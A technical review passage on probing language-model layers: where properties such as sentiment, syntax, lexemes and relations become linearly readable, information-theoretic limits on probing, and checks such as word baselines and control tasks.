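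In all these experiments, word assembly happens mainly in the early layers, and Busigin and Pinter give a range of 6% to 30% of depth. Word assembly can explain low scores there if the label depends on rare words, technical terms or names, which tokenisers often split. It explains much less if the label depends on "good" and "bad", which are usually single tokens. Busigin and Pinter studied only words that have a single-token form, which they split artificially, so their results don't show whether words that always come in pieces are assembled the same way.

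### When the information is there but a line can't use it

Sometimes a linear probe fails even though its vector holds everything it needs. Suppose a vector has just two entries. The first, $s$, is +1 if a review contains the word "good" and –1 if it contains "bad". The second, $n$, is –1 if the review contains "not" and +1 if it doesn't. The label $y$ is whether the review is favourable, and it equals $s \times n$:

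| Review | $s$ | $n$ | $y = s \times n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | +1 | +1 | +1 (favourable) |
| not good | +1 | –1 | –1 (unfavourable) |
| bad | –1 | +1 | –1 (unfavourable) |
| not bad | –1 | –1 | +1 (favourable) |

Together, $s$ and $n$ determine the label, but a linear probe gives $s$ one fixed weight. That weight must be positive to separate "good" from "bad" and negative to separate "not good" from "not bad". Therefore, no straight line on a plot of the four points can separate the two favourable reviews from the two unfavourable ones.

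A threshold rule can classify at most three of the four reviews correctly. The rule "favourable if $s + n > 1$", for example, misclassifies only "not bad". A probe fitted by logistic regression does even worse if the four reviews are equally common. Neither $s$ nor $n$ predicts the label on its own, so the loss is lowest when both weights are zero, and the probe assigns every review a probability of 0.5. The probe therefore scores at chance, even though its input fully determines the label.

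Now add a third entry equal to $s \times n$. A probe that puts all its weight on this entry gets every review right. Linear operations can't produce the product, but an MLP can, since for these values

$$s \times n = |s + n| - 1 = \max(0,\, s+n) + \max(0,\, -s-n) - 1$$

When $s$ and $n$ agree, their sum is 2 or –2 and the result is 1. When they disagree, the sum is 0 and the result is –1. The MLP needs two hidden neurons for this, one for each maximum. Most current models use smoother functions that can approximate the same calculation. In a real transformer, attention would first have to bring "not" to the position of "good" or "bad", as it does with the pieces of a word.

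If only 10% of the reviews contain a "not", and "good" and "bad" are equally common in both the negated reviews and the rest, a logistic regression probe puts its weight on $s$ and classifies 90% of the reviews correctly. Sentiment can therefore look readable at layer 0 in a dataset of ordinary reviews, even though the same probe would score near chance if half the reviews were negated.

### Can a layer add information at all?

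*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, by Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), raises a basic objection to the idea that information about a label builds up with depth. Its authors measure what a representation reveals about a label by their mutual information, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. As with Alain and Bengio's image networks, the data processing inequality says that computation can't increase this quantity. Pimentel and colleagues added that it doesn't fall either, provided that no two sentences ever produce the same vectors. Write $X$ for the text, $Y$ for the label and $H_\ell$ for the vectors at all positions in layer $\ell$. The model computes $H_\ell$ from $X$, and if every text has its own $H_\ell$, it is possible in principle to recover $X$ from $H_\ell$. Applying the inequality in both directions gives

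$$I(Y;X) \;\ge\; I(Y;H_\ell) \;\ge\; I(Y;X)$$

so the two amounts are equal. Pimentel and colleagues made this argument about BERT, a model that reads a sentence in both directions, but it holds for any layer that meets the condition. A perfect probe with access to every position would then produce a flat depth profile, and its score would depend on the language and the label but not on the model.

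In 2020 the condition was a mild assumption. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved a stronger version for decoder-only models. Under standard initialisation and training, two different prompts have zero probability of producing exactly the same vector, even at the last token alone. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with matching vectors.

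Their method recovers a text exactly from the vectors at every position in one layer. Starting at the first position, it runs candidate tokens through the model until one produces the observed vector. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each following position until the end of the text. This takes far more computation than a linear probe, which has just one weight for each entry of the vector.

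The proof also changes the meaning of Feucht and colleagues' "erasure". When their probes can no longer identify the earlier pieces of a word, the states still determine those pieces, but in a form that a linear probe can't use. Similarly, *Where meaning lives* (2026), a study of psychological properties of words, warns that low linear scores in final layers don't show that the information is gone.

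The inequality implies that if a probe scores low at layer 2 and high at layer 16, the information it uses at layer 16 was already somewhere in the text's layer 2 vectors, because layer 16 depends on the text only through them.

### Usable information

The usual reply to Pimentel and colleagues is that mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but nobody can use it without decrypting it first. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) turned this example into a theory in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They first choose a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear probes. The reader's remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the set can reach:

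$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct label after seeing $X$. Usable information is the drop in uncertainty compared with a reader who doesn't see $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, the data processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information.

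The negation example shows the difference between mutual information and usable information. With four equally common reviews, there is one bit of uncertainty about the label. The pair $(s, n)$ determines the label, so the mutual information between them is also one bit. The best linear probe on the pair still assigns probability 0.5 to every review, so the usable information for a linear probe is zero. Adding the product $s \times n$ as an input raises the usable information to one bit and leaves the mutual information unchanged.

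Pimentel and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. They acknowledged that a model might make information easier to extract, and said that researchers needed a rigorous definition of ease. Their own results also suggested that ease of extraction matters. They trained probes to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's vectors or fastText word vectors, which ignore context. In theory BERT's vectors hold at least as much information as fastText's, but in six languages the probes extracted slightly less from them. With the training data available, even deep probes can't always find all the information in the vectors.

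In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) measure the information that a learner can extract after seeing a given number of labelled examples. Processing can increase this measure too, by making the label easier to learn. With very few examples, though, probes trained on BERT's large vectors overfitted and predicted worse than if they had ignored the input. A score near chance at an early layer may therefore depend on the size of the training set as well as on the layer.

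A simpler reply is that Pimentel and colleagues' equation covers all positions together, while attention adds information to a single position, such as a final full stop. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that, after the first layer, the last vector is at least slightly different for every text. However, in their tests two vectors counted as different if they were more than a millionth apart, and a difference that small would be of no practical use to a probe.

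### What "not yet built" can correctly mean

Three sets of short sentences show how much a low score at layer 0 depends on the method used to read the activations. Each sentence ends in a full stop, and the table shows whether a probe could separate the labels, given enough training examples.

| Sentences to tell apart | Last token, any probe | Mean of all tokens, linear probe | Mean of all tokens, nonlinear probe |
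|---|---|---|---|
| "The film was good." / "The film was bad." | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same two sentences and their versions with "not", labelled by verdict | No | No | Yes |
| "The dog bit the man." / "The man bit the dog.", labelled by who was bitten | No | No | No |

A reader with the separate vectors for all positions, in order, could solve all three, so the early layers contain the information in every row. Some pooled vectors don't contain it, and others contain it in a form that a linear probe can't use.

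It is fair to call a label "not yet built" if this means that the model has no direction, at the chosen position and layer, from which a linear probe can read it. Attention may not have brought the necessary words there, the model may still be assembling the pieces of a word, or no MLP may have combined the parts into something like $s \times n$. This doesn't mean that early layers contain little information overall. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that linear probes identify the current token best in the earliest layers and much less well around the middle.

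Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing the probe or the way token vectors are pooled. If mean pooling works at a layer where the last token fails, the information is in the text's vectors but has not reached the last token in a usable form. If a small nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails on the same vectors, the information is there in a form the linear probe can't read, unless the nonlinear probe has learned to compute the label itself. If every combination fails, the layer may lack the information, but the labels may also be noisy or the texts too few. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures what a layer's vectors add to a baseline such as layer 0. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing each score with the best scores possible from simple inputs and from the full input.

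"Built by layer $n$" can mean different things, even with the right readout method. Kaplan and colleagues found that artificially split words in Llama2-7B match their normal embeddings most often at around layer 15. In the same model, Busigin and Pinter could copy the final piece's vector after layer 2 and get at least 80% of the way to the intact word's representation near the output. These results are compatible because the vector holds the information later layers use to produce the word by layer 2, but doesn't resemble the word's own embedding until much later.

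## Which properties become readable at which depth

If early layers score low because the model hasn't yet put a label into a usable form, labels that take less computation should become readable earlier. Recognising the word "bat" takes none, because its embedding already identifies it. Working out that "bat" is the subject of "slept" requires the neighbouring words, and working out what "it" refers to in a later clause may require words much further away. Good evidence shows that word identity is readable early and that relations between words are most readable near the middle of a model, but the evidence that grammar becomes readable before meaning is much weaker.

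### The classical pipeline in BERT

Much of the early work used BERT, which Google trained to fill in missing words. It uses context from both directions, so every word's vector can draw on the whole sentence.

Older language software often analysed text in a series of steps. In "The bat slept because it was tired," a part-of-speech tagger labels "bat" as a noun. A parser groups "the bat" into a phrase, or constituent, and marks "bat" as the subject of "slept", a relation called a dependency. Named-entity recognition picks out people or places. Semantic role labelling works out who did what, and coreference resolution links "it" to the bat. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order, using these six tasks and two others on semantic relations and on finer properties of the participants in an event.

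For each task, the probe received only the vectors of the words in question, such as "it" and "the bat", so anything it learned about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. It read a weighted mixture of all the layers:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell \, h_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $\gamma$ rescales the result. The mixing weights $s_\ell$ are positive and add up to one. Training sets them along with the probe, so a large weight suggests that the probe found that layer useful. The average layer, weighted in this way, is the centre of gravity:

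$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\ell$$

Tenney and colleagues also trained a series of cumulative probes. One read only layer 0, the next read layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full model. If $F_\ell$ is the F1 score of the probe that reads everything up to layer $\ell$, the gain from that layer is $\Delta_\ell = F_\ell - F_{\ell-1}$, and the expected layer is

$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

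An invented model with three layers shows how the two measures work:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Cumulative F1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Gain | | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The centre of gravity is 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.9. The expected layer is (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.15) / 0.30, or about 1.8. The expected layer excludes the examples that the probe already gets right at layer 0.

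Tenney and colleagues found that, as they expected, parts of speech came first in the 24-layer BERT-large, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer BERT-base showed the same general order. Each task tended to concentrate at a similar relative depth in both models, which is another reason to compare models by relative depth.

The two measures gave different results for many tasks. The largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to the many examples that the probe can guess from shallow statistics, and say that only the hard ones need the later layers. At layer 0, for instance, the probe already got 89% of the part-of-speech tags right.

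The semantic tasks were also harder to locate than the syntactic ones. For semantic relations and participant properties, the mixing weights were almost equal across all layers. A task with equal weights on layers 0 to 24 has a centre of gravity of 12, and so does a task that depends on layer 12 alone. The centre of gravity is therefore of little use unless the weights are concentrated.

The order sometimes reversed in individual sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. In later layers, they identified it as the one getting "smoked", and then relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team. The semantic role came before the final entity label, although entity labels belong earlier in the pipeline.

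*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. The models' mixing weights rose and fell several times across the layers, and distinctions between parts of speech were readable in different layers. The study therefore advises against taking features from a single best layer.

### How firm is the order?

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, trained a separate probe on each layer of BERT-base. They concluded that surface information is at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Their ten tasks and the best layer for each were:

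| Level | Task | Best layer (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 3 |
| Surface | Which word the sentence contains | 4 |
| Syntactic | Depth of the parse tree | 6 |
| Syntactic | Sequence of top-level phrases | 7 |
| Syntactic | Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 9 |
| Semantic | Number of the subject (singular or plural) | 6 |
| Semantic | Number of the object | 7 |
| Semantic | Tense | 9 |
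| Semantic | Whether two joined clauses are swapped | 9 |
| Semantic | Whether a noun or verb is replaced | 12 |

The two surface tasks stand out, but all three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic tasks peak in the same range, between layers 6 and 9. Some of the semantic labels are also debatable, since tense and number are arguably matters of grammar.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested statistically whether higher-level tasks have later best layers. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings pair by pair and is 1 if they agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The $\tau$ between a task's level and its best layer was 0.596 for all ten tasks but only 0.269 without the surface tasks. Many of the peaks are also nearly flat. On the tense task, for example, accuracy at layers 6 and 11 differed by no more than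 0.3 percentage points.

Eight tasks are too few to show whether there is an order. Even if the two rankings were unrelated, $\tau$ would vary by about 0.3 from one set of eight tasks to another, so a value of 0.269 is compatible with either no order or a moderately strong one.

Niu and colleagues then reanalysed the results of Tenney and colleagues. Across the eight tasks, the expected layer correlated strongly with the pipeline order (0.933), but the centre of gravity did so only weakly (0.319). They distrust the expected layer because it averages layer numbers, which show the order of the layers but not the distance between them, and because the gains on the most semantic tasks are so spread out. The largest single gain came in the first four layers on every task, and in the first layer on six of the eight. The semantic tasks differed mostly in that smaller gains continued into later layers.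 Niu and colleagues argue that the data fit another account equally well, in which surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through all the layers, with semantic information spread more evenly.

They also built their own probe, GridLoc, which learns how much weight to give each token and layer, separately for every sentence. Training it from 20 random starting points for 30 rounds each gave 600 results per task. From these results, they calculated a $\tau$ of 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. The layer that received the most weight varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.6 layers for tree depth and 2.4 for tense.

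The choice of token was much more stable. GridLoc focused on the subject noun in nearly every layer when predicting the subject's number. The one exception was tree depth, where the probe gave prepositions the most weight at layer 3.2 on average and nouns at layer 7.3. Both are parts of speech, so a strict pipeline would not explain the four-layer gap.

An experiment that uses no probe labels gives better support for the order. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, fitted a Gaussian distribution to the vectors of ordinary text at each layer and measured how unlikely the vectors of other sentences were. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, grammatical errors began to look unusual at earlier layers than semantic oddities. Violations of common sense didn't look unusual at any layer. That may be a limit of the method, because the model's word predictions generally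 detected the anomalies better, especially the semantic and common-sense ones.

These findings support a difference between the depth at which surface properties become readable and the depth at which other properties do. They also suggest that harder examples of a task need more layers. They don't support assigning syntax to one block of layers and semantics to the next.

### Word identity and inflection in newer models

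The BERT studies compared tasks that differ in many ways at once. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compared just two properties of the same words, the lexeme (the base word, such as "walk" for "walked") and the inflection (such as past tense or plural). They probed 25 models, from BERT-Base to models with 8 billion parameters, in six languages. Each word appeared in a full sentence, and if the tokeniser split it, they used the vector of its last piece.

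The accuracies of their linear probes in English show the main pattern and some exceptions:

| Model | Property | 0% depth | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | Lexeme | 0.858 | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.564 | 0.507 |
| | Inflection | 0.934 | 0.971 | 0.977 | 0.966 | 0.951 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Lexeme | 0.980 | 0.928 | 0.865 | 0.829 | 0.772 |
| | Inflection | 0.942 | 0.982 | 0.974 | 0.966 | 0.953 |
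| Llama 3 8B | Lexeme | 0.864 | 0.794 | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.749 |
| | Inflection | 0.912 | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.962 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Lexeme | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.781 |
| | Inflection | 0.915 | 0.977 | 0.966 | 0.973 | 0.958 |

Inflection is readable at every depth, which makes sense because an ending such as "-ed" usually identifies it. It becomes slightly more readable after the earliest layers, which may be because forms such as "walk" can be infinitive or present tense depending on the context.

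The lexeme is usually easiest to read at the start of the model and harder later, but the decline isn't always steady. In Qwen2.5 7B, the score is highest at a quarter of the depth. In several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, it recovers partly at 75% of the depth before falling again. The decline is steepest in Turkish, where average accuracy falls from about 0.95 to 0.25.

Difficulty could explain some of the gap between the two properties, as Li and Subramani acknowledge. There are far more lexemes than inflections, and the probes made most of their errors on rare words. But difficulty can't explain the whole gap. When Li and Subramani probed two models at different points in training, lexeme accuracy tended to fall as training went on, although the task stayed the same. Training seems to shift the models' representations away from the individual word.

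Li and Subramani describe the lexeme as becoming less linear with depth, but their results support this only weakly, because small nonlinear probes scored only slightly higher than linear ones at most depths. The lexeme information that both kinds of probe miss is probably still in the vectors, as Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies for decoder-only models.

A probe's accuracy can also stay flat across layers while what it relies on changes. Li and Subramani trained a second set of probes on random labels, one for each word form, which a probe can learn only by recognising the words. They reported the margin by which accuracy on the real labels exceeded accuracy on the random ones. For inflection in BERT-Base, it grew from 0.348 at the start of the model to 0.609 at the end. Subtracting these margins from the inflection accuracies in the table gives the accuracy on random labels, which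 fell from 0.586 to 0.342. Inflection accuracy hardly changed, but memorised words could explain less of it in later layers.

For the lexeme, the margin stayed close to zero in most models. Li and Subramani conclude that most of the high accuracy in early layers comes from surface correlations. The task almost guarantees this result, because a lexeme is nearly a label for an individual word.

### Factual, emotional and inferential concepts

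*Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested labels more abstract than the lexeme or inflection of a single word. It proposed that models usually acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers, an idea it calls "concept depth". Its tasks fall into three groups of increasing complexity: factual, emotional and inferential. A factual task might ask whether a simple statement is true, an emotional one whether a review is positive, and an inferential one whether a conclusion follows from several facts. In Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen models, probes could handle the simpler tasks in shallow layers but typically needed deeper layers for the more complex ones.

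This fits the idea that the number of computing steps matters, but grouping tasks into facts, emotions and inferences doesn't measure that number directly. Sentiment, for example, can be readable at layer 0 in ordinary reviews but not in a set where half the reviews contain a "not", so two emotional tasks with the same labels can have different depth profiles. Datasets for the three groups can also differ in length, vocabulary and label quality, and any of these could change the profile.

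Jin and colleagues also found that adding noise to the input, or storing the model's weights with less precision, could delay good probe scores until deeper layers. They interpret this as slower conceptual understanding, but some of the delay could be a side effect of using a threshold. Suppose accuracy is 0.62 at layer 4, 0.71 at layer 8 and 0.80 at layer 12, and the onset is the first of these layers to reach 0.70, which is layer 8. If noise lowers every score by 0.03, the onset moves to layer 12, even though the shape of the curve hasn't changed. Onset layers are therefore only comparable between studies with similar noise and thresholds.

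### Relations, structures and rules

Three studies from 2026 tested properties that depend more directly on how the parts of a text fit together.

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) used the model's own answers as labels to train probes. They gave the model a sentence such as "Yesterday, we watched a movie" with an instruction to name its tense, and recorded the probabilities of "past", "present" and "future". They then ran the sentence without the instruction and trained a linear probe on its last vector to reproduce those probabilities. They did the same for a sentence's language, truth and subjectivity.

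To compare the model's probabilities $p$ with the probe's probabilities $q$, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{y} p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the probe's probabilities match the model's exactly. If the model gives "yes" a 90% probability on a yes-or-no question, the divergence is about 0.02 when the probe gives it 83% and about 0.23 when the probe gives it only 60%. Those are also the average divergences for tense at the last layer of the two models tested, Llama-3.1-8B (0.02) and Gemma-2-2B (0.23).

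Valer and colleagues found that surface features emerged in early layers and more abstract properties peaked in the middle layers. Of the four properties they studied, language and tense are often evident from single words, while truth and subjectivity usually depend on the whole sentence.

The labels are the model's own answers, so the probe can score well even when the model is wrong. Llama-3.1-8B often failed to recognise subjective sentences, but a linear probe on its middle layers could still roughly predict its wrong answers. This design tests whether the model's later answer is already readable from the sentence alone, whereas most probing studies test whether the correct label is readable.

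In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) probed for whole networks of relations. They wrote short descriptions of family trees, spatial layouts, metro maps, ordered variables, and people who help or follow one another. A family description might state that Amelia is the mother of James and that Joseph is his father. The statements were in random order, and each text ended with a question listing all the names in a fixed order, such as "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?" They probed the names in this final list, where the model's representation of each name can include information from the whole description.

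Their polar probe learns a matrix $B$ that maps the difference between two names' vectors into a smaller space:

$$\delta_{ij} = B\,(h_i - h_j)$$

The length of $\delta_{ij}$ should match the number of steps between the two people in the family tree, so direct relatives end up close together. Its direction should show the type of relation, such as "mother of" or "father of". Diego-Simón and colleagues scored the probe by Spearman's rank correlation between predicted and true values, which is 1 when the two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

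In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with 32 layers, the scores peaked around layers 12 to 15, a relative depth of roughly 0.38 to 0.47. The correlation reached about 0.80 for which entities are related and 0.50 to 0.70 for the type of relation. In a randomly initialised copy of the model, both correlations stayed near zero at every layer, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the result.

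This is one of the clearest cases where a low early score means "not yet built", because at layer 0 the vector for "James" in the final list is the same however he is described.

The family-tree result departs from this pattern in one way, because the type of relation was already fairly readable in shallow layers. Diego-Simón and colleagues think gendered names are the likely reason. The embedding of "James" is enough for a probe to rule out "mother" as his relation to someone, though not to identify whose father he is. Metro maps have no such clue, and their type scores were lower and peaked later.

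The peak also depends on how complex the structure is. For metro maps and for people who help or follow one another, adding two entities cut the type score by more than half. Scores also fell when the test texts used new names or new wordings for the relations. The representation the probe found carries over to new family trees but is not completely independent of wording.

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to recognise patterns in four-word sequences, then tested it on sequences made from a different set of words. For example, the pattern ABBA could appear as "cat dog dog cat" in training and "oil pig pig oil" in testing. Because the two sets share no words, the probe cannot succeed by learning that "cat" often goes with ABBA. It needs a direction that represents the pattern itself, which requires the model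 to have compared words at different positions.

Transfer worked best in the middle layers, where a similar probe for the identity of a visible word did worse. Li and Subramani's results suggest the same tradeoff, since individual words become harder to read as models process them in context.

Zhang and colleagues trained these probes on what each layer adds to the residual stream, not the running total, so a lower score in a late layer doesn't mean the model has lost the pattern.

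### Comparing the results

The table lists these results roughly from simple to abstract. Most of the studies describe peaks more precisely than onsets, so some onsets are approximate or missing.

| Property | Model | Onset | Peak | Probe type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexeme | Llama 3 8B | 0% depth | 0% depth | Linear |
| Inflection | Llama 3 8B | 0% depth | 75% depth, but nearly flat | Linear |
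| Sentence length | BERT-base | – | Layer 3 of 12 | Classifier on each layer |
| Part of speech | BERT | Layer 0 | Earliest of the pipeline tasks | Mixture of layers |
| Syntactic tasks | BERT-base | – | Layers 6–9 of 12 | Classifier on each layer |
| Semantic tasks | BERT-base | – | Layers 6–12 of 12 | Classifier on each layer |
| Coreference | BERT-large | Largest gain in layers 1–4 | Latest of the pipeline tasks | Mixture of layers |
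| Factual, emotional and inferential concepts | Gemma, LLaMA, Qwen | Shallow for simple tasks, deeper for complex ones | – | Classifier on each layer |
| Surface features of sentences | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B | Early layers | – | Linear, trained on the model's answers |
| More abstract features of sentences | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B | – | Middle layers | Linear, trained on the model's answers |
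| Type of family relation | Llama 3 8B | Shallow layers | Around layers 12–15 of 32 | Polar |
| Which entities are related | Llama 3 8B | – | Around layers 12–15 of 32 | Polar |
| Symbolic patterns | Qwen3 | – | Middle layers | Linear, tested on new words |

The studies agree most about the two ends of this range. Properties that a word's own embedding reveals are readable from the start, while those that require the model to relate several words, and that no single word reveals, are most readable around the middle layers. The order of everything in between is less certain. Li and Subramani report in their review that He and colleagues (2024) could read syntactic structure in the first third of GPT-2's layers, while features that link syntax and meaning were harder to decode. This fits the classical order better than the BERT results do, but features that are harder to decode don't necessarily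 appear in later layers.

Much of the disagreement comes from assigning each task a single depth, even though some examples in a task are much easier than others. Part-of-speech tagging seems to be finished at layer 0 for the 89% of tags that need no context. The remaining 11% include the cases that show whether the model uses the rest of the sentence. A dataset with more ambiguous words would shift the accuracy curve toward later layers, even with the same model and labels.

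The depth at which a property appears readable also depends on the measure. For the same BERT model and many of the same tasks, cumulative gains point to layers 1 to 7, while mixing weights point to layers 9 to 20. Cumulative probes show how early most examples become solvable, and mixing weights show which layers a probe weights most heavily when it can use them all. An ordinary probe on a single layer measures neither of these, and it can miss information that is split between layers.

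The choice of which activations to probe can change the shape of the accuracy curve across layers, even when the model and the label stay the same. When Li and Subramani probed attention outputs, lexeme accuracy in the middle layers was about 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 in the residual stream. Someone who looked only at the attention outputs might conclude that the model had lost the lexeme, even though it was still readable in the residual stream.

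## How to tell meaning from wording in a probe score

Words that reveal the label can raise a probe's score at an early layer, before the model has combined information across the text. Weak data can lower the score at any layer, even if the model represents the property well. A depth profile alone doesn't reveal either problem, so each needs separate checks.

### Word baselines

The quickest check is the probe's score at layer 0. Leung (2026) tried this on Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer model, and posted the results on a personal website as *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*. The first dataset put positive and negative adjectives into fixed templates. No adjective in the 48 test prompts appeared in the 144 training prompts, but the probe still got every test prompt right at layer 0. Splitting by word didn't help because similar words have similar embeddings, so a probe that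 has learned "wonderful" can also classify "glorious". The embeddings encode meaning here, but only the meaning of single words.

In the second dataset, some adjectives came with a negation and the label depended on both, as in the $s \times n$ example. Accuracy on 64 test prompts then looked very different:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

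With so few prompts, the accuracy from guessing has a standard error of about 0.06, so layers 1 to 3 are hard to tell from chance, and the clear rise starts at layer 4. Both datasets concern sentiment and both probes reach 1.000, but only the second curve gives evidence about where the model combines words. Leung points out that this curve shows the layer at which the combination becomes readable, but not which components produce it. Other models or templates could need more or fewer layers.

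Most natural texts fall between these extremes. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B to tell ten emotions apart in short descriptions of situations. They compared the probes with a TF-IDF classifier, which counts words and gives less weight to those that occur in most texts.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
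| TF-IDF | 54.6% |
| Probe at layer 0 | 54.5% |
| Probe at layer 11, the best layer | 63.6% |

TF-IDF and layer 0 score almost the same, as expected with mean pooling. The best layer beats guessing by 54 points but beats word counts by only 9, or about 72 of the 800 test texts. Only those 9 points could reflect anything the model computed from context.

The gap between a probe and a word-based baseline depends heavily on the label. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF classifiers reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), because slurs and stock phrases are enough to identify most cases. For sentiment, TF-IDF reached 0.83, against 0.97 for a method that used activations. The baseline also depends on the amount of training data. For toxicity, it scored 0.836 with 500 labelled texts and 0.904 with about 5,082,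 so a baseline trained on too little data makes a probe look better than it is.

### Test texts with misleading words

A word baseline can show that wording alone predicts the label, but not whether the probe relies on wording. Researchers can check this by testing the probe on texts whose words usually go with a different label.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studies probes for harmful requests using XSTest, a set of prompts in which the same alarming words appear in both classes, such as "kill" in questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on a type of prompt missing from its training data. In four base models, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC, so they relied on more than vocabulary. On prompts from other sources, the margin ranged from 0.03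 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful, so part of what they detected was the appearance of harm. Tsatsos also cites Wang and colleagues (2026), who found that word-count classifiers matched probes for malicious requests and that both failed on new kinds of text.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation, and whether it changes anything in the world. They also wrote test requests whose wording suggests the wrong label. One mentions a report called "Current Stock", which sounds like a live inventory, but the requested number is already in the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three labels right for 94.0% of ordinary requests and 60.5% of misleading ones. A bag-of-words classifier fell from 83.3% to 38.6%. The probes still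 did much better than guessing, which would give 12.5%, but wording accounted for some of their original score.

One of the three labels, whether a request changes anything, is close to a vocabulary test because Choo and colleagues assigned it strictly by the request's verbs. They counted "verify availability and book" as a change but not "find a hotel". The probe's 99.2% accuracy on this label is therefore weak evidence of an abstraction, even though its best layer was halfway up the model. Rizwan and colleagues found that wording effects could persist at depths where individual tokens had become harder to read, so depth alone doesn't rule them out.

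### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough weights can also learn the right label for each word by heart. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily it can do this. In their main example, the real task is to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it the same in every sentence. If "bat" drew "adverb", it counted as an adverb everywhere. As with Li and Subramani's random labels, a probe can learn these tags only by recognising the words. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

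$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers above its word embeddings:

| Layer | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

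On ELMo's layer 1, the linear and nonlinear probes have almost the same accuracy, but the nonlinear probe is much better at memorising. It also mislabelled names such as "Environmental Systems" as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined separate signs of a plural and a proper name, so the label reflected the probe's computation and not ELMo's.

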